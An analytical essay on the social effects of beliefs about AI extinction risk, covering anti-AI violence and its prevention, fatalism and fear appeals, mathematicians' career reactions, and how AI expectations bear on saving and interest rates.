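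The European incidents belong to an older tradition that Lubrano, in his book *Stop the Machines*, calls anti-technology extremism. He finds it mainly among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. Its followers see technology as a single "mega-machine" in which every part supports the others and people are only cogs, so they want to destroy it altogether. They believe it threatens people's livelihoods and identity, and the survival of humanity or nature. Their goal is quite different from pausing one technology. Most of this extremism also predates public concern about AGI. In 2012, for example, two Italian anarchists shot the head of a nuclear engineering company in the legs.

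Kaczynski is this tradition's most famous figure, and his admirers could adopt AI as their new target without changing much else. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), an essay by Jordyn Abrams for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, distinguishes extremists whose whole aim is to destroy technology, or one technology such as AI, from those who use hostility to technology in pursuit of another aim. Either kind could use a forecast of extinction to recruit. The man arrested in Rome allegedly ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers, so the audience for such arguments is not negligible, although following a page takes little commitment.

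The attacks on mobile phone masts in spring 2020 show more clearly that a belief can cause violence by itself. People set out to damage masts because they had read that 5G, the new generation of mobile networks, was spreading Covid. The claim was false, so the harm they feared cannot have provoked them. Someone who attacks an AI company, by contrast, may be moved partly by real harm, such as the suicides that families have linked to chatbots. Veilleux-Lepage thinks this gives hostility to AI a firmer basis than the 5G attackers had.

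### What researchers have counted

Lubrano sees the attack on Altman's home as another step in a quiet escalation over about fifteen years. He may be right, but he notes that there is no comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks and that existing databases often misclassify them. Many even list Kaczynski as an environmentalist. Without a full count, it is hard to tell whether attacks have become more frequent or reporters and scholars have just begun to notice them.

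Existing figures depend heavily on definitions. Veilleux-Lepage cites a dataset of 194 attacks on American infrastructure between 1970 and the middle of 2025, across all ideologies. He also reports that a single group, the Earth Liberation Front, carried out 239 major arson and bomb attacks from 1995 to 2010. The second number is larger either because many of the group's targets did not count as infrastructure or because the sources counted differently. The same problem arises with AI. Two days after the firebombing, San Francisco police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge over a shot allegedly fired toward Altman's property. Counting that as a second attack would double the number of attacks on his home, but nobody has established that AI was involved.

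*The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, covers 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots of every motive in 2025, a total 27% higher than in 2024. Fifty people died. Violence over AI emerged while political violence in general was rising, which makes it harder to attribute that violence to AI.

Veilleux-Lepage does not forecast how many attacks will happen or when. He proposes categories for thinking about the problem and does not test them against a representative set of cases. He does expect violence to shift, arguing that as executives hire more guards, attackers may turn to researchers on open campuses, the power supply of data centers and local politicians. The Soufan Center (2026), a New York research organization that studies terrorism, thinks this is already happening, because some of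 the most threatening language in its survey of online discussion concerned local decisions about data centers. But anger over local projects could equally explain the evidence. The shooting in Indianapolis came four days before the attack on Altman's home, and whoever fired the shots had a quarrel with Gibson himself over a project in the district, with nothing to suggest that they would have preferred to attack a chief executive.

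The Soufan Center had already noticed calls to destroy data centers "before they destroyed people's livelihoods" when it published an earlier analysis (2025). In that analysis, the center suggested that people's beliefs about AI and jobs may drive violence more than AI's actual effect on jobs. Its example was a data center in Kathmandu, Nepal, that protesters set on fire, but that data center had nothing to do with AI, and the protesters had many other grievances, including corruption.

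Abrams cites a survey study of American adults that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence. But generally anxious people may also be more inclined to endorse extreme measures, in which case technology would explain little of the association. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko distinguish radical opinions from radical action, and very few people who express support for violence in a survey go on to commit it. Most grievances never produce a lasting campaign of violence, so the most useful question for now is how new causes for terrorism have emerged in the past. McCabe (2026) asked this in October in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

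### Millions of believers, very few attackers

Very few people who believe AI is likely to cause human extinction become violent because of it. After the 2024 election, about 174 million Americans told the Census Bureau that they were registered to vote. If 27% of them hold this belief, as in The Argument's poll, that makes about 47 million people. As far as anyone knows, one of them has attacked somebody mainly for that reason, and he has not been convicted. Even if the authorities had missed nine similar attacks, there would have been one for every 4.7 million believers. If believers had been behind all 74 attacks and plots of 2025, there would still have been only about one for every 635,000 believers.

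These figures are rough, because a single event in a year is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from close to zero to five or six a year. Answers to the same pollster's questions about political priorities also suggest that many of the 47 million hold the belief loosely, so the risk among people who are really convinced must be higher. If only 10,000 Americans had organized their lives around the expectation of extinction, one attacker in a year would be a rate of one in 10,000, which is hundreds of times the rate of political violence among American adults in general. Nobody knows how many such people there are, so it is unclear which rate is closer to the truth.

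Veilleux-Lepage responds to the same objection by arguing that widespread grievance is only a precondition, and that other processes turn a small number of aggrieved people toward violence. That is a reasonable reply, but because hundreds of millions of people meet the precondition, his framework gives the police little help in identifying who is dangerous.

Searching for attackers by their beliefs would work very badly. Suppose that ten of the 47 million believers were planning an attack, and that the police had a test that identified all ten and wrongly flagged only one in a hundred of the rest. That test, far more accurate than any real one, would still flag about 470,000 harmless people, or roughly 47,000 for every attacker.

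### Reducing the risk

Physical protection has the fewest drawbacks. Security staff put out the fire at Altman's home and confronted the attacker at OpenAI's headquarters before he could get in. Companies are already spending more on it. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change* reports that SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs, paid his private security firm $4 million last year, twice as much as two years earlier. Local politicians usually have no guards, and their home addresses are often public. Protecting them would cost far less than protecting a billionaire and may do more good, since the bullets fired in Indianapolis entered the politician's house.

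The groups that warn about AI can make violence unwelcome, and mostly do. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), published on the day of the attack, called it "utterly indefensible." PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, and Elmore vets its volunteers. But a ban mainly protects the group. Moreno-Gama left Stop AI's forum after a moderator gave him the right answer, then wrote his posts about warriors on a site where nobody was moderating him. In hindsight, a private conversation with someone he respected might have helped more than a warning. That is a lot to ask of volunteers, who see many angry messages and can't know which few matter.

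Altman responded that fear of AI is justified but that everyone should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics." This is partly self-serving, since his critics want to restrain his company. People who think there is a serious chance of extinction should say so, and asking them to give a lower number than they believe would be asking them to mislead the public about a danger that may be real. But they can tone down their rhetoric without being dishonest. A campaigner can say that the risk is 30% without saying that doom is inevitable, and can oppose what a company does without portraying its chief executive as the murderer of everyone's children. It also helps to mention what peaceful campaigns have achieved, since the argument for an attack depends on the belief that such campaigns achieve nothing.

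Surveillance is the response most likely to backfire. More than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents show federal and local agencies building a new threat category called "anti-tech extremism," according to MLXIO's *AI Hatred Sparks New Threat Label*, which summarizes WIRED magazine's reporting. The documents come from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centers, where police and federal agencies share intelligence. Gadget Review's *Why the FBI Now Sees “AI Criticism” as Domestic Terrorism* reports that contractors monitor "neo-Luddite" Discord servers for these centers, and that police intelligence reports mention More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news organization, because it covered the local effects of a data center in Georgia.

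Agencies have good reason to look for people like Moreno-Gama, and reading public posts is not the same as treating their writers as criminals. Keeping a file on a news organization is much harder to defend. Veilleux-Lepage and Lubrano, who study extremism and take the threat seriously, warn against treating opposition to AI as a security problem. Most of that opposition is lawful, and much of it is well founded. When the authorities treat protest as extremism, protesters have one more reason to think that peaceful means are closed to them.

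The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* offers a better approach, which is to watch for signs that someone is moving toward action, such as a specific target, scouting or the means to carry out an attack. By that standard, the weeks of preparation that prosecutors describe would have justified an investigation, but "it's time to actually act" did not. Police rarely see such preparation unless someone who knows the person tells them. In November 2025, they learned of the alleged threat to OpenAI's staff because people called them. Activists who expect to end up in an intelligence file will be less willing to call.

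## When people conclude that nothing can be done

A person who thinks that AI will kill everyone, and that no law or protest can stop it, is probably far more likely to give up than to attack anybody. Such fatalism attracts no police and few reporters, so it could be common without anyone noticing. If enough people became fatalistic about AI, they might stop voting, campaigning or studying, and could lose a real chance to prevent the disaster they feared.

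### Why high stakes are not enough

Perceived efficacy is how far people think that they, or a group they belong to, can reduce a danger. It matters because acting is worthwhile only when

expected reduction in risk × what is at stake > cost of acting.

Suppose a campaigner could lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With about eight billion people alive, that would save eight lives on average, which justifies a good deal of work. If the campaigner thinks they can't lower the chance at all, they will expect to save no lives, whether eight billion are at stake or eight trillion. Describing the danger more vividly therefore gives a fatalist no new reason to act.

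The reason to act on a risk depends on how much people can change it, not on how high it is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 95% but thinks a treaty could lower it to 90% has a strong reason to campaign for the treaty, while someone who puts it at 5% and thinks nobody can change it has no such reason. A gloomy forecast is therefore not in itself fatalism, though people can easily hear "we will almost certainly die" as "nothing will help."

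Optimists can reach the same conclusion. Someone who is sure that superintelligence will cure cancer and stop global warming by 2035 may see no point in training as an oncologist or cutting emissions. This fatalism is comfortable, so optimists have less reason to question it. It harms them and others only if AI arrives later or does less than they expected.

Experts' public arguments can encourage both fatalism and complacency. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to break down guests' arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. In its summary, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy holds that controlling superintelligence permanently is "effectively unsolvable," like building a perpetual motion machine. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, holds that people can manage catastrophic risks through gradual development and countermeasures.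 Neither view justifies doing nothing, though a listener could take it that way. Even if nobody can control a superintelligence, people can still decline to build one, and somebody has to develop LeCun's countermeasures.

Koçak and colleagues found that the two men agree about the current state of AI and both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. If fatalism about AI rests on beliefs like these, and not on indifference, evidence can weaken it.

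### What frightening messages do

Health researchers have argued for decades about whether frightening people makes them act. A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to change behavior. The communication scholar Kim Witte developed one of the most widely used theories of fear appeals, the extended parallel process model. As *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* describes it, people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems serious, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether an effective remedy exists and whether they could carry it out.

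In the model, people who feel able to avert the threat respond with danger control, meaning they try to avert it. People who feel helpless turn to fear control and try to reduce their fear instead of the threat. They may avoid the subject, deny the danger or resent whoever brought it up. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of warnings about alcohol, uses the term reactance for this resentment. It would be hard to tell people who are controlling their fear of AI from people who were never afraid.

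The evidence for the model comes mostly from health. According to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, a study of pro-vaccination messages, an early meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of studies) by Witte and Mike Allen found that fear appeals changed behavior as long as people believed they could protect themselves. A broader meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues in 2015 found that fear appeals improved attitudes, intentions and behavior, and identified no circumstances in which they backfired. These findings are evidence against the view that frightening warnings generally make people give up.

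Some individual studies have found the reverse. When the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed parents pictures of sick children to persuade them to vaccinate, more of the parents came to believe the false claim that vaccines cause autism. Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the evidence as a whole. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes one camp that thinks fear appeals work only in very rare cases and otherwise make people defensive, and another that thinks they generally work. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favors using them.

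Much of this research measures what people say they will do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages mostly improved attitudes and intentions. The only study of the 54 that recorded behavior compared flipcharts with and without a fear appeal and found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine. A warning about AI could likewise change what people tell a pollster without changing what they do.

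Unlike some health warnings, warnings about AI also can't recommend a single step that would protect people. Fear appeals seem to work better when they recommend doing something once, such as getting vaccinated, than when they ask for repeated effort. A frightened citizen can write to a legislator or join a campaign, but must keep at it for years, and the result depends on what governments and companies do.

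Climate change is a closer comparison, because it is also a shared danger that no individual can stop. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One of them used bleak information to provoke negative emotions. It increased people's willingness to share climate information by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. But none of the 11 got people to work harder at a tedious task that funded tree planting, and several made them do less. Hopeful messages failed on that task too, so the result doesn't show that gloom in particular discourages effort, but it suggests that alarm is better at getting people to share information than at getting them to work.

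*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* compared many strategies and found that telling people their carbon footprint, a method environmental agencies widely promote, failed to change their behavior. One possible reason is that the figure reminds people how little difference they can make alone.

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns

Critics also worry that extinction warnings will make people stop caring about the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity. Others read about AI's present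 harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how much they would matter.

The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on these ratings, in points. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the chance that some results would look significant by luck.

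| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 (not significant after correction) |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | Not measured | +0.36 (not significant after correction) | +0.07 (not significant) |
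| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | Not measured | −0.42 (borderline after correction) | +0.11 (not significant) |

People who read the extinction headlines thought AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, but their concern about present harms did not consistently drop. The only result that fits the critics' worry is a 0.42-point fall in how much participants thought present harms would matter, which did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely.

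Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence that reading about one frightening topic doesn't make ordinary readers indifferent to others. They are weaker evidence about fatalism, because the main results measure what people believed, not whether they felt able to do anything. Hoes and Gilardi also recorded whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to action, but they leave that result out of the article's main text. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of reading about extinction every day.

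Talk of extinction could affect institutions differently from individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, notes that the experiments do not show whether such talk changes what officials regulate, which experts they consult and what funders pay for. A legislature has limited time, so it could neglect present harms even if every voter still cared about them.

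### Young mathematicians and their careers

Career decisions affect people's lives more than ratings on a scale do, so they could be better evidence of fatalism. Mathematics is a good field to examine because AI has advanced so fast there. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, between September 17 and October 8, 2026. In the preceding months, AI had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Almost 70% of respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the past couple of months.

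The other survey answers were nearly as bleak. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, and that 76.3% of those who answered the question expected tenure-track jobs to become harder to get. In *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026), Alberto Romero adds that 77% felt less motivated to do research and only 10% felt more motivated.

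Romero sees the survey as a sign that mathematics is dying. He fears that those who leave will not be there to help later generations who might want to learn it. If so, the belief that mathematics is finished for humans could become a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense. Machines might prove every theorem, but whether any humans still understood the proofs would depend on how many people had stayed in the field.

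But people can change their plans without despairing. People in despair give something up without replacing it, or are more certain of the outcome than the evidence justifies. Most of these mathematicians seem to be doing neither. According to Radar Digital, 56% were undecided and only 8% had decided to change course, as one would expect of people waiting for more information. One respondent planned to carry on for now but be ready to leave later. Another would move into AI safety if worried enough about extinction and convinced of being able to make a difference. These two conditions correspond to the two judgments in Witte's model, the size of the threat and one's power to reduce it.

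Many of their reasons were also about money and would make sense to someone who had never heard of superintelligence. One respondent imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 worth of AI use for a professor and $40,000 a year for a postdoc. Others said they would not enjoy a job spent supervising AI. It is reasonable to leave work one no longer likes for work with better prospects, even if those prospects don't turn out as expected.

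The loss of motivation looks more like fatalism. One respondent found it hard to do research or attend seminars when "none of the individual work will matter much in the future." Another had avoided at least two projects because AI might solve the problem first. Avoiding such projects is a sensible way for one person to keep from wasting two months, but it does harm when many people do it. Several respondents had become reluctant to share unfinished work because a colleague with a powerful model could finish it before them, and a field is a worse place to work when people hide their ideas.

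A few respondents thought that extinction made the whole subject trivial. One wrote of being "more primitively worried whether there will be people to do math" than whether math would be rewarding. For these respondents, fear of extinction does push other concerns aside, unlike in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi. But ranking extinction above the future of mathematics is consistent for someone who thinks extinction is likely. It would become fatalism if the person also concluded that nothing could be done, and someone who is considering a move into AI safety has concluded the opposite. A student who leaves university to work on preventing a catastrophe is not fatalistic either. That choice may be rash, because a degree is useful in most futures, but a student who expected to fail would have little reason to make it.

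Brandenberger and colleagues warn against treating their survey as rigorous. It spread through email lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to answer. Almost all the responses came before October 6, when OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems, and opinions may have changed since. The survey records intentions, and many people who think about leaving academia stay.

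Young scientists also lower their expectations sharply after bad news that has nothing to do with AI. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical researchers soon after the American government began major changes to science funding in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The two surveys asked different questions, so their numbers are not comparable, but the reaction is similar. When a profession's prospects worsen, people who have not yet secured a job in it look elsewhere.

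Most of the discouragement among mathematicians seems to be a response to what AI can already do. Even without forecasts of AGI, a student who had watched a model prove in an hour what had taken weeks would have reason to reconsider a career in mathematics. Forecasts probably add to the discouragement, because students must guess what AI will be able to do by the time they apply for permanent jobs. One respondent wrote that even someone hired next year would wonder what value they could bring in five or ten years.

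Some established mathematicians think that the young are giving up too easily on what humans can contribute. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, argue that AI will not make mathematicians obsolete but will shift their work toward understanding, judgment and communication and away from being the first to prove a theorem. They propose that universities hire people on the basis of talks, discussions and oral examinations as well as papers. In Witte's terms, this would raise efficacy, because students could still become good at something that counts. Students have some reason to be wary of such reassurance. Brandenberger and colleagues started their survey partly because famous mathematicians were speculating about these questions "from the safety of a secure job." Changes to hiring criteria would persuade students more than essays would.

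### The dispute over "death with dignity"

A dispute among people who have thought about extinction for years is a better test of whether the belief leads to giving up than surveys, since most respondents have thought about it only briefly. On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, had a new strategy called "death with dignity." The title was partly an April Fool's joke, but the forecast was serious. According to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a critical reply, Yudkowsky claims that humanity is very likely doomed because making AI safe is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. He argues that people should still aim to maximize the log odds of survival, and that they can best do this by trying to die with dignity.

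The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. Going from a 1% to a 2% chance of survival roughly doubles the odds, from 1/99 to 2/98. Going from 50% to 67% also doubles them, from 1 to 2. The gains are 1 and 17 percentage points, but they are about equal in log odds. Someone who counts in log odds can therefore see progress even when success is very unlikely. The choice of units changes how the effort feels but not which action is best, since whatever raises the probability of survival most also raises the log odds most.

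The critical reply accepts the forecast and the aim for the sake of argument but objects to the mindset, which its writer finds "demotivating and depressing." Its title offers an alternative from card games, where an "out" is a card that could still win the game for a losing player. Players who look for their outs work out what would have to happen for them to win, then play as if it will. The writer grants that some people may do better with the original framing.

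*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* defends Yudkowsky's post as a remedy for fatalism. People who care about humanity's survival but think nothing they do has a decent chance of securing it often do nothing at all. They may abandon their research, lie in bed with depression or spend a high salary on short-term pleasures. A goal they can make progress toward, such as a more dignified death, may keep them working. Yudkowsky wrote that dignity did not mean accepting death and ceasing to fight. He also meant the idea to restrain readers who might think a hopeless situation justified reckless or unethical schemes. That restraint matters because Moreno-Gama seems to have accepted the argument for violence.

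Both sides thus feared inaction but disagreed about what to say to prevent it. MIRI's later actions count against the charge of defeatism, because after losing hope in one way of preventing extinction, it took up another. It announced that policy and communications would probably become a higher priority than research, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book calling for a halt to the development of superintelligence.

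However, MIRI's staff are a poor guide to how its readers reacted. The post badly upset some readers, while others seemed to take it calmly. People who quietly gave up on the field because of it had no reason to write a reply, so the debate comes mostly from those who kept going, and nobody seems to have counted those who gave up.

### How common fatalism is

Few voters who expect extinction treat AI as a priority, and helplessness is only one possible reason. Two pieces of evidence count against it. There is demand for slowing or controlling AI, and people who thought nothing could help would have little reason to ask for either. Billet also found that only belief in a supernatural end was associated with less support for extreme measures.

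Researchers could test this better by asking the same people how likely they think extinction is, whether governments could prevent it and whether they themselves could help, and then checking months later what they had done. If fatalism were common, people who were very afraid and felt they had little control would do less than people who were only moderately afraid. Without such a study, there is only weak evidence that forecasts of extinction have made many people give up.

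The evidence of discouragement is much stronger among people whom AI has surpassed at the work they trained for. Mathematicians were among the first, and most of them are still working. If fatalism spreads, it will probably start with people who have watched a machine do their job, and they will need a reason to think their effort still makes a difference.

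## Saving, investing and market scares

People who stop saving because they expect extinction or limitless wealth will be poorer later if they are wrong. If millions of people act on the same expectation, interest rates rise for everybody, and share and bond prices can move years before the technology arrives.

### How expectations affect interest rates

Suppose someone can spend a dollar now or lend it for a year at an interest rate r, after inflation. Most people would rather have the dollar now, and d measures that impatience. The lender may also not live to spend the money, and p is the chance that humanity goes extinct during the year. Finally, a lender who expects to be richer next year will value an extra dollar less then. If spending grows at a rate g, an extra dollar loses about c × g of its value to the lender, where c measures how quickly that value falls as spending rises. When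 c is 1, someone who spends 2% more values another dollar about 2% less.

Lending and spending are equally attractive when

(1 + r) × (1 − d) × (1 − p) × (1 − c × g) = 1.

As long as all the rates are small, this is very nearly the same as

r = d + p + c × g.

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use a version of this formula that counts the risk of extinction as part of impatience. They point out that expecting either extinction or an economic boom makes people less willing to save, so borrowers have to pay higher interest rates to attract savings.

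The table gives examples with d = 1% and c = 1. Growth is 2% in every row except the last, where it is 30%, the rate at which Chow and colleagues call AI transformative.

| Belief | Yearly chance of extinction | Interest rate r | Chance that humanity survives 30 years | Value today of $1,000 due in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal growth, no extinction | 0 | 3% | 100% | About $410 |
| 10% chance of extinction every ten years | 1.05% | About 4% | 73% | About $300 |
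| 5% chance of extinction every year | 5% | 8% | 21% | About $100 |
| 30% growth, no extinction | 0 | 31% | 100% | About 30 cents |

A worker who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% a year would need a return of 8% to keep saving as before. If the bank pays 3%, the worker will spend more now, but one person's choice does not change the interest rate. If most investors agreed with the worker, the rate would rise toward 8%, and a bond that promises $1,000 in thirty years would lose about three quarters of its value. Pension funds hold such bonds, and governments and home buyers would have to pay more to borrow.

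The risk of extinction also differs from the ordinary risk of dying. Many people save to leave something to their children, but in an extinction the children would die too, so that reason to save would disappear.

Chow and colleagues list several conditions under which a forecast of fast growth would not raise interest rates. People who are unsure whether AI will make them rich or put them out of work may save more as a precaution. With c = 1, this lowers r by half the variance of growth, or about half a percentage point if growth is uncertain by ten points either way. People who care only about how much they have compared with their neighbors gain nothing from a boom that lifts everyone equally, so they have no reason to save less. Extra money could also stay valuable if inventions kept giving people something new worth buying, such as a treatment that adds years of life. These exceptions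 apply only to forecasts of fast growth, so a forecast of extinction would still raise interest rates.

### Fear of nuclear war

The best evidence that people save less when they expect a catastrophe comes from the Cold War. The economist Joel Slemrod proposed that a greater threat of nuclear war makes people plan less far ahead and less willing to put off spending. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod 1986) added a measure of how threatened the public felt to a standard statistical model of American saving since the Second World War. An early version of the study, *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod 1982), reports a large effect on private saving under every measure of the threat, but cautions that the tests are not conclusive. One country's history can't settle the matter, because tense years also differed from calm ones in many other ways.

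Slemrod (1990) then compared 19 rich countries between 1981 and 1984 in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, and found that the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower for each 10% rise in the share of people who thought a world war was likely. That is too large to be the direct effect of those people's fear. Even if the 10% means ten more people in every hundred, and they earned average incomes, each of them would have had to cut their saving by 41% of their income. Countries where many people expected war probably differed in other ways that the study did not capture, or the fear extended well beyond those who told pollsters that war was likely.

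A study of individuals avoids some of these problems. Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990, when the Cold War was ending. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and planned to save less. The pattern held after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics, so gloominess or poverty is less likely to explain all of it.

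All three studies point the same way, though Slemrod worked on each. None randomly assigned the fear of nuclear war, and the 1990 survey relied on what people told an interviewer about their money. Still, the results match the formula's prediction, and the fear of nuclear war resembles the fear of AI in important respects. Humans would have caused the war, experts disagreed about how likely it was, and nobody could say when it would happen.

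A smaller study tested believers who did have a date. Harold Camping, an American Christian broadcaster, predicted that God would take the saved up to heaven on May 21, 2011, and that the world would end that October. Before May 21, the economists Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered some of Camping's followers money, varying how much they would pay before and after that date (*The Economics of Faith*, 2012). Someone certain of the prediction would see a payment due in June as worthless, however large, while someone who only professed to believe it would have a reason to wait for the bigger sum.

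The believers passed up the financial incentives, according to a Religioscope (2013) report on a talk by the economists. This is better evidence of conviction than any poll, because they gave up money. It is weaker evidence of how people would treat their life savings, since the prizes were small by comparison. The economists also modeled faith as something people are willing to pay for, so a follower may have turned down the later money partly to stay loyal. Camping's followers are an extreme case in the formula because their p was close to 100%, while most people who worry about AI put it far lower.

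### What bond markets imply about AI

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first applied this reasoning to AI in an online post. Interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so they thought that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or financial markets were badly wrong. Their later paper finds that real interest rates were higher when forecasters expected faster growth. It uses forecasts for 89 countries and bonds whose payments rise with inflation, which give a direct measure of the real rate.

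Basil Halperin repeated the argument in March 2026, after three years of rapid progress in AI. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he put the 30-year real interest rate at 2.75%. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but within the normal range and far below what a forecast of 30% growth would imply. He thinks most of the rise since the pandemic comes from efforts to control inflation. He also says that interest rates can't show whether investors expect growth of 5%.

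Under the formula, a 10% chance of extinction spread over thirty years is only about 0.35% a year, so it would add about a third of a percentage point to the 30-year rate. An even chance would add about 2.3 points. Ordinary events often move interest rates by a third of a point, so a rate of 2.75% is compatible with a widespread belief in a 10% chance of extinction. It is still good evidence that investors as a group don't think extinction or explosive growth is nearly certain. Bond prices also reflect the views of people with a lot of money to lend, so someone who is almost certain of extinction but owns no bonds has no influence on them.

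*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Interest rates on long-term American government bonds fell around these dates, contrary to the simple prediction that they would rise. The fall averaged more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and rates stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted an earlier date for general AI.

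Taken at face value, the formula implies that each release made investors expect slower growth or a lower risk of catastrophe, which is an odd response to faster progress. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI might shift wealth toward shareholders, so households that buy safe bonds expect to become poorer even as the economy grows. The rich might save much of what they gain and put it into bonds. Or investors may think AI will improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The data can't show which explanation is right, but Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, because news about it moves the prices of assets not directly related to AI.

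The general rise in interest rates doesn't seem to come from AI either. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Most estimates of the US natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But in the three days around each major AI release, the changes in the paper's four estimates added up to a fall of between 0.23 and 0.35 points each. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

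Beliefs about AI may matter more at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, than in the bond market. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, modestly raised his estimate of the natural interest rate because he expects AI to increase productivity. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Fed, argues that AI will lower costs and inflation, which would let the Fed keep interest rates lower. If the Fed followed Warsh's forecast and the productivity gains did not arrive, rates would be too low and prices would rise. If it followed Barr's forecast and that proved wrong, rates would be too high and people would lose jobs they could have kept.

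### Saving more instead of less

A forecast of transformative AI could also make people save far too much. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI one day replaces all human labor. The income that workers earned then goes to whoever controls the AI, and each household's share depends on how rich it is at that point, so every household tries to become richer than the others beforehand.

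In the model, all households start out equal and hold the same beliefs, so they all save more, consume less and end up with the same share as before. Caleb Maresca, the economist who built the model, calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's sensible choice leaves everybody worse off. Interest rates still rise, because owning capital now brings a claim on the future as well as a profit, and lenders require enough interest to make up for giving up that claim. With AI forecasts from Metaculus, the one-year rate is about 16%, against 3% without the competition between households. With a more gradual forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, it is about 10%.

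Households in Maresca's model save about 80% of everything the economy produces, which he admits is extreme. The result also depends on the assumptions that growth jumps to 30% a year and that wealth decides who controls the AI. When he removes the competition for wealth, households run down their savings for the first 5 to 12 years, as Chow and colleagues would expect. Whether people save more or less thus depends on whether they think AI will benefit everyone or only those who already have wealth.

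Maresca has since shown that the effect on interest rates can also go the other way. In his newer model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the paper's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). According to Blockworks, a financial newsletter, he says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". Because the theory allows interest rates anywhere from 0% to 16%, it is a poor guide to what investors believe.

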